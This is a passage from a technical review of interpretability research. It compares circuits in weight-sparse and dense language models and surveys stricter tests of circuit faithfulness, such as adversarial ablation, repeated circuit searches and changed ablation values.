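Each attention layer and each MLP layer has one bridge before it. The bridge's encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by the AbsTopK function, which keeps only the values largest in magnitude. Its decoder is a linear map in the other direction. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose learned features are the residual channels of a working model.

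The training objective includes the usual pretraining loss and three others:

1. **Matching activations.** The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse. The loss is the squared error of these predictions, normalised for scale.
2. **Dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some layer, an encoder translates the result, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The loss is the KL divergence between this output and the dense model's normal output.
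3. **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model goes first, a decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The loss again measures the difference from the dense model's normal output.

Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every combination of sparse and dense layers. A model with L attention and MLP layers in total has 2^L combinations. A four-layer transformer has eight such layers and 256 combinations, while an eight-layer transformer has 65,536. The second and third losses include only the combinations that switch between models once. There are two of these per bridge, or 16 for the four-layer transformer. Gao and colleagues describe this restriction as a first-order approximation.

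To test whether the third MLP layer of the sparse model does the same job as the third MLP layer of the dense one, we would naturally replace only that layer. This requires switching into the sparse model and back out, a path that the approximation leaves out of training. The activation-matching loss still encourages the layers to correspond, since both models should be in equivalent states before and after each one. But it allows some error at every bridge, and a path with two switches combines the errors of two bridges.

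### Steering the dense model

Gao and colleagues tested whether changing one understandable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect on the dense model. They pruned the sparse model on a task and hand-picked a channel that seemed important and easy to interpret. They then measured how the channel's activation differed between two prompts with different right answers, and used the decoder to translate this difference into a change in the dense model.

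Because the decoder is linear, each sparse channel corresponds to a fixed direction in the dense model. For example, suppose a channel is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote, so switching from double to single changes it by −4. If the decoder's weights from that channel to the first three dense channels are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1, those channels change by −2, 1 and −0.4. The researchers corrected for the different scales of the two models, applied the change to what the next dense layer reads, and varied its strength from zero to the full difference.

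The first experiment used the string-closing task with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse one. The sparse model's circuit resembled the earlier string circuit, and the chosen channel carried the quote type into the final attention layer. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and changed the signal to resemble a single quote. The probability of the dense model closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

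The second experiment tested how the dense model predicts whether a line ends in a colon. In Python, `while True` needs a colon, but `return True` ends with a new line. A second sparse model, with bridges to the same dense model, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and changed this signal at the input to the final MLP layer, as if the line had been `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment.

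These results show that the translated directions have the causal effect in the dense model that the sparse model predicts. This is much more specific evidence than a correlation between losses. It also doesn't depend on the pruned circuit being faithful, because the dense model is intact apart from the change.

This success is partly expected, because the third bridge loss trains the decoder to produce activations that lead the dense model to the right output. A complete translation should therefore already carry the quote type in a form the dense model can use. The new finding is that a single channel's contribution is enough to shift the answer.

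The experiments don't show how the dense model computes the quote type, or whether it also stores the quote type elsewhere. The second experiment's result might be weaker because the model also carries information about the colon elsewhere. The experiment changed only what the final MLP layer read, so any information about the colon that earlier layers had already sent towards the output would have stayed the same. An imperfect translation could also explain the weaker result.

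Gao and colleagues call the bridge work preliminary, and two hand-picked channels can't show how much of a dense model a bridge captures. The code for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* also trains bridges, so other researchers could repeat the test on channels chosen at random.

### Connections in a one-layer dense model

A sparse model would be most convincing as a stand-in for a dense one if dense models contained a sparse network hidden among useless connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a network in the dense one-layer transformer mentioned earlier, which has 2.9 million weights.

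The model's residual stream has only 256 channels, but the model must connect 4,096 possible input tokens with 4,096 possible outputs. Multiplying the weight matrices along each path gives the strength of every direct connection, such as that from one input token to one output. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret, and kept the remaining error as a separate correction. They obtained about 331 million connections in total, of which about 105 million help determine the attention pattern.

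Some of these connections make no sense. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. The researchers attribute such interference weights to the narrow residual stream, which forces unrelated connections to share the same channels.

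The direct path from the input scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts the correct token, "E", because all three give it a fairly high score and its total is the highest.

The researchers measured each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss would rise without it, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. The "utions" connection was about a thousandth as effective as the strongest ones from the same token.

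As reported earlier, removing the least effective 70% of connections raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by just under 0.1. Both increases are small next to the model's loss of 3.38 nats. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of 8.32. The dense model therefore has many connections it hardly needs.

But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million connections, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is close to the original number of weights, performance was much worse. They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen connections:

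| Connections to keep | Share of all connections | Approximate number | Compared with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that help on average | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 times |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 times |

The first row overstates how many connections clearly matter, because many of the effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The other two rows add up the effects of individual connections, and the total may differ from the effect of removing many connections together. But even the smallest set has more connections than the original model has weights.

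This is possible because the connections are not independent. Each original weight contributes to thousands of them, so a few weights can produce many useful connections, and the model still works despite the harmful ones that come with them. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. A weight-sparse model loses much of this sharing, which may be partly why it needs so many more resources.

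Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that many individual weights in their sparse models had a large effect on the loss, while hardly any in the dense models did. The dense models seem to spread their computation over many weaker contributions.

The number of useful connections also depends on how we describe the model. Suppose 1,000 upper-case tokens can each be followed by any of 1,000 others. Listing every pair takes a million connections, but a single "upper-case" unit between them would need only 2,000. The Anthropic researchers think a better set of units might reveal a much sparser model, and they see their result mainly as evidence against the units they used.

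Nobody knows whether such units exist for most of what a dense model does. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a dense layer can be a compressed version of a sparse one, but they built the sparse layer first and trained the dense one to imitate it. An ordinary dense model may have no sparse original to recover.

### What a sparse stand-in would miss

In the one-layer model, going from 90% to 99% of the total helpfulness would take about 37 million more connections. If larger dense models are similar, a sparse stand-in could capture most of the benefit with the strongest connections and still omit a very large number of weak ones. A connection can have a small average effect because it is always weak or because its input is rare. In the second case, it may still decide the prediction whenever that input occurs.

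A sparse model could also misrepresent the dense model by being too accurate. Interference is part of how a dense model behaves, and some of its mistakes presumably come from harmful connections. A sparse model without those connections would not make the same mistakes, so its circuits could not explain them. The bridge losses train the sparse model to copy the dense model's output, including its errors, but the ordinary pretraining loss trains it towards the right answer. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing bridged models to study interference in dense ones, and cases where the sparse and dense models' outputs differ would be especially useful for this.

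Rare behaviour is a particular problem because all the bridge losses are averages. Suppose a dense model has a mechanism that matters on one token in 100,000. If the sparse model lacks it and the KL divergence is 1 nat higher on each of those tokens, the average rises by only 0.00001 nats. The loss therefore puts little pressure on the sparse model to learn the mechanism, and a good average match would not reveal that it is missing.

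To save computation, Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would also make the relevant mechanisms active on more of the training data. If the mechanism in the example were active on one token in ten, omitting it would raise the average loss by 0.1 nats, which is enough to affect training. The bridged model would still cover only the mechanisms that the chosen prompts activate, so if the prompts included no examples of a particular kind of deception, it would not be trained to reproduce that mechanism.

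## Which stricter tests reveal what a circuit omits?

A circuit can pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity and still omit much of what the model does. One reason is that researchers usually test a circuit under the conditions used to find it. Stricter tests change one of those conditions, such as which nodes outside the circuit stay active, how the model normalises, or what replaces an ablated activation. Most of the results come from other kinds of models, but nearly all the tests would also work on weight-sparse language models.

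### Ablating only some of the outside nodes

The usual sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. This checks only one combination of ablations, and pruning searches for circuits that do well under it. If the outside nodes are irrelevant, ablating any subset of them should also leave the answer unchanged.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this idea into a procedure for splitting a network's weights into parts:

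1. Give each part an importance g, from 0 if the model doesn't need it on this input to 1 if it does.
2. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each part, and multiply the part by g + (1 − g)r.
3. Run the model and compare its output with the intact model's.
4. Repeat with new random numbers.

A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while parts with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. If the output changes as these strengths vary, at least one of the supposedly irrelevant parts matters.

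Random draws can miss rare, damaging combinations of strengths. A later version of the method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), adds an adversary, which is an optimiser that looks for the strengths that change the output most.

The earlier example of cancelling nodes shows why this matters. A model has 500 nodes that each add 0.1 to the margin and 500 that each subtract 0.1, so it can't do the task. Suppose pruning returns a circuit of 50 or 60 helpful nodes. We can ablate all the other nodes, ablate each with a probability of one half, or let an adversary choose:

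| Nodes in the circuit | Loss, all others ablated | Average loss, random half ablated | Loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 helpful | 0.007 | 0.18 | 45 |
| 60 helpful | 0.002 | 0.12 | 44 |

Only the larger circuit meets the usual target of 0.15 under random ablation. Neither circuit meets it under adversarial ablation, which keeps the 500 opposing nodes and ablates the helpful ones outside the circuit.

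A circuit's worst-case loss can't be lower than the intact model's loss, whichever nodes the circuit includes, because the adversary can ablate nothing and leave the model intact. A circuit for an ability that the model lacks, like the one in Drori's nonsense task, would therefore fail against a strong enough adversary.

### Six parts or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a dense language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 parts, each reading one direction in the activations and writing another. They then looked for the parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

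| How the search treated the other parts | Parts kept | Probability of "her" under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated them all | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| Ablated them randomly | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| Ablated them randomly and adversarially | 150 | 0.443 |

Only the adversary reveals a problem with the six-part circuit, which looks excellent by the usual standard. With everything else ablated, the circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the intact model's. It also passes the random test, with a probability of 0.969, and predicts "her" after "The lady lost".

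The six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger circuit, so they are not spurious. One pathway passes the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. Ablating one of these parts from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts can produce "her" but can't suppress other pathways that favour different words. The small circuit therefore describes part of the mechanism correctly but omits whatever suppresses those other pathways.

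Even the 150-part circuit is incomplete. With everything else ablated, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, but this falls to 0.443 under attack. The stricter test also made the circuit much harder to interpret, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150 parts.

### Why the adversary needs limits

An unrestricted adversary can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant nodes each shift the margin by 0.01 on each prompt, up or down at random. An adversary that chooses new ablations for every prompt can keep only the nodes that lower the margin, about half of them, and reduce it by about 50, which would be enough to break most circuits.

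If the adversary has to use the same ablations on all 128 prompts in a batch, most of the noise averages out, and the adversary can lower the average margin by only about 3.5. A faithful circuit with a margin of 5 would still favour the right answer, but a node that consistently pushes against that answer would lower the margin as much as before. Bushnaq and colleagues share ablations across prompts in this way when they evaluate their whole set of parts.

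The result also depends on how many optimisation steps the attack uses. The KL divergence between the attacked model's predictions and the intact model's was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The attacks on the "her" circuits used only four steps. Comparisons between circuits are fair only if the attacks are equally strong. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so a failure under a very strong attack doesn't prove that a circuit is incomplete.

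The pruning algorithm for weight-sparse models already has a mask for every node, so it would need little change to set each node outside the circuit to a value between its average and its normal activation, instead of always to its average. A researcher who commented on Drori's post recommends random or adversarial ablation of this kind, and says it makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary. That is plausible because many outside nodes stay active, which keeps the residual stream closer to its normal size.

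### Comparing sparse and dense models with normalisation under control

Drori froze the normalisation scales and showed that normalisation can make circuits in weight-sparse models look smaller than they are. Researchers can test whether it also distorts comparisons between sparse and dense models by pruning both without letting normalisation amplify the remaining signals. If the sparse model's circuits are then no longer smaller than the dense model's, amplification was responsible for the difference.

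Zhang made this comparison in vision transformers. At each normalisation step, the pruned model divided by the larger of its own scale and the full model's scale on the same image. Unlike frozen scales, this clamp lets the scale rise if ablation makes the activations larger.

Zhang also compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. If a model assigns 10% of images to a class, a circuit that never does so still agrees with it 90% of the time. Zhang instead used Cohen's kappa,

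κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for that circuit and 1 for a perfect one. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits to match. The average target was 0.69.

The dense model's circuits contained about 11,100 of its 74,160 nodes on average. In four models with 70% or 90% of their weights removed, the circuits averaged roughly 420 to 620 more nodes (0.57 to 0.84 percentage points). The difference is small, and about a third of the classes had smaller circuits in the pruned models. But all four averages were reliably above the dense model's, so pruning did not make the circuits smaller overall.

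Without the clamp, a comparison at matched κ would have favoured the sparsest models by making their circuits look smaller. When Zhang removed the clamp, the average κ of the dense model's circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63, while that of the 90%-sparse models' circuits fell only from 0.74 to about 0.7.

Zhang briefly retrained the models after pruning, which alone could have enlarged the circuits. A dense model retrained the same way had circuits 0.24 points larger than the original model's, but the 70%-sparse model's circuits were 0.58 points larger than the retrained dense model's.

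Mean ablation may also have disadvantaged the pruned models because they are more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models about half and the 90%-sparse models almost none. Zhang therefore repeated part of the comparison using activations from other images instead of averages. The 70%-sparse model's circuits were still 1.09 points larger than the dense model's, but the 90%-sparse model's circuits no longer clearly differed in size from the dense model's.

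Zhang's models became sparse only after training, so results from them may not apply to models that are sparse while they learn. To test Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure, researchers would have to apply the clamp or frozen scales to both the sparse and dense language models from that study and count nodes as well as edges.

### Searching again for a different circuit

A pruning run returns one circuit, even if others would perform the task equally well. Researchers can look for alternatives by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing parts of earlier circuits. If they find a very different circuit that also performs the task, the first may not be the whole mechanism.

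*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits, A and B, for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a dense model. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, tested with all other connections set to zero. Both circuits chose the right name on every example. A had 1,158 connections and B had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

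The researchers eventually found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank as they found more. One search returned a circuit with only three connections. None of the three was necessary, since the search still found good circuits after the researchers removed any one of them.

When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. What remained included 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections, and B can do the task perfectly on its own. This result suggests a possible alternative to their conclusion that a model normally supports a task through many different mechanisms at once.

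Either B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, or other connections, when active, stop B from working. In the second case, B works only because the search removed the connections that interfere with it, and an adversary could expose this by restoring them. The three-connection circuit raises the same concern, because GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections of this kind and therefore nearly six trillion possible sets of three.

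Different circuits can also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They made separate sets of prompts from rare and common tokens and searched for circuits several times on each set. This produced 75 circuits from five dense models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

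The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. If the model used separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, each circuit should work best on the kind of prompt it came from. The researchers therefore tested every circuit on all the prompts. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token were also useful for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

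They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected this too.

Repeated searches are most informative when researchers also test each circuit on new prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different but worked on one another's prompts, so the variation mostly did not affect performance. Drori's repeated runs on a weight-sparse model were more worrying because some of the circuits failed on prompts that the intact model could handle.

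Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that testing can hide omissions. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, so much of a circuit's score can come from connections that its diagram leaves out.

### Does removing the circuit harm other tasks?

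A circuit may be necessary for a task only because it contains general-purpose parts that every task needs. Researchers can check this by removing other tasks' circuits and measuring how much performance on the original task drops. If it drops as much as when they remove the original task's own circuit, that circuit explains little about how the model does this task in particular.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried this with six tasks, including addition and science questions, on five dense models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each example, they scored attention heads and whole MLP layers by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples.

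Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks shared many MLP layers, and under the first method two tasks' circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%.

When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead of whole layers, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons in a circuit varied much more between examples. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples typically made up less than 5% of any one example's circuit, compared with about 80–90% for the larger components. A circuit made only of the recurring neurons would therefore omit most of what the method identified as important for each example.

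Gao and colleagues' nodes are also small, so their circuits may be specific too. But because their algorithm uses the same mask for every prompt in a task, the circuit can't show whether different prompts rely on different nodes. With 20 tasks, researchers could measure how much removing each task's circuit affects every other task. Some removals would probably hurt other tasks, since some of the tasks overlap.

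Zhang tested specificity in the opposite direction, by removing 70% of a dense vision transformer's weights without retraining and then restoring only the removed weights in one class's circuit. The removal cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

Across 100 classes, repairing a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total fall in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or in random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. This is good evidence that the circuits contain most of what each class specifically depends on. But the circuits contain about 15% of the model's nodes, so the result isn't evidence that a circuit of a dozen nodes would do equally well.

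### Changing what replaces an ablated activation

The next test keeps the circuit the same but changes the values that replace everything outside it. For example, researchers can prune with mean ablation, then test the circuit using zeros or activations from other prompts as the replacement values. If performance collapses, either the original values were supplying something the circuit needs, or the new ones are disrupting it.

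In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained small additions to the weights of dense language models so that each behaviour would fit into fewer connections. The connections outside a circuit carried activations from a second prompt with the same form but a different answer.

In one task, the model had to fill in the third argument's name in the documentation of a Python function. There were four names to choose from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The circuits in all three models below were meant to do this task, but they gave very different results when Senthil Kumar switched to mean ablation:

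| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

One possible explanation is that the second prompt changed the argument names but kept the function's layout, so connections outside the circuit could still carry the position of the third argument, while an average over many prompts might not. If so, the two failing circuits omitted the part of the computation that finds the right argument. But their accuracy of 0.00 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the averages also pushed them toward wrong answers.

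The circuit that still worked had kept the largest share of its model's connections. This fits Senthil Kumar's conclusion that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement values as more of the model is ablated. Circuits of about the same small size from the original models, without the added training, were similarly sensitive. The original models' circuits that worked under every rule generally kept most of the model.

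Other tests can miss this problem. Senthil Kumar checked every subset of the connections in 19 circuits with up to 13 connections each, and 11 of the circuits had no smaller subset that still worked. Those 11 contain nothing superfluous under the original rule, but they may still omit something the model uses or fail under another rule.

Weight-sparse models are good candidates for the same test because their circuits keep a very small share of the nodes. Drori compared mean and zero ablation, but searched for new circuits under each. Testing the same circuits under both would show how much the smaller ones depend on the removed nodes being set to zero.

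### Testing the method on a model with known units

Researchers rarely know what a complete circuit should contain, but they can get closer to knowing by working with a model whose basic units they know in advance. If a search for a circuit misses units that this model uses, it may also miss units in an ordinary model.

The activation-sparse language model that Korznikov and colleagues introduced in October 2026 is meant for tests of this kind. Only a few of its neurons are active for each token, so researchers can list them and see exactly what each one adds to the residual stream. The neurons are also much easier to describe. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether it was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model of similar capability.

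One of Korznikov and colleagues' circuits accounts for how the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The intact model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to the circuit until the circuit recovered 95% of the probability, which took only 11 neurons. Some respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or a named character, and the rest promote verbs, including "eat". Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron sharply reduced the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate".

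When the researchers removed the 11 neurons and kept everything else, "eat" still had about 20% of its original probability, or roughly 0.2. That is high for one word among thousands, so something outside the circuit also supports the answer. It could be other neurons or the attention layers, which the circuit doesn't include and which stayed active. The sentence may also make "eat" likely even without a complete account of Jack's hunger.

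As described earlier, removing the circuit also left substantial support for the answer on some other prompts. A small circuit that reproduces the answer can therefore omit other computation that supports that answer, even when the neurons are easy to understand.

However, we can know a model's units without knowing its circuits. Nobody designed the path from "hungry" to "eat", so there is no correct list of neurons to compare with the 11. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, so it could confirm that random ablation recovered them, but those networks are far simpler than a language model. A stronger test of pruning would be to build two separate ways of closing a string into a small weight-sparse model and see whether the search finds both.
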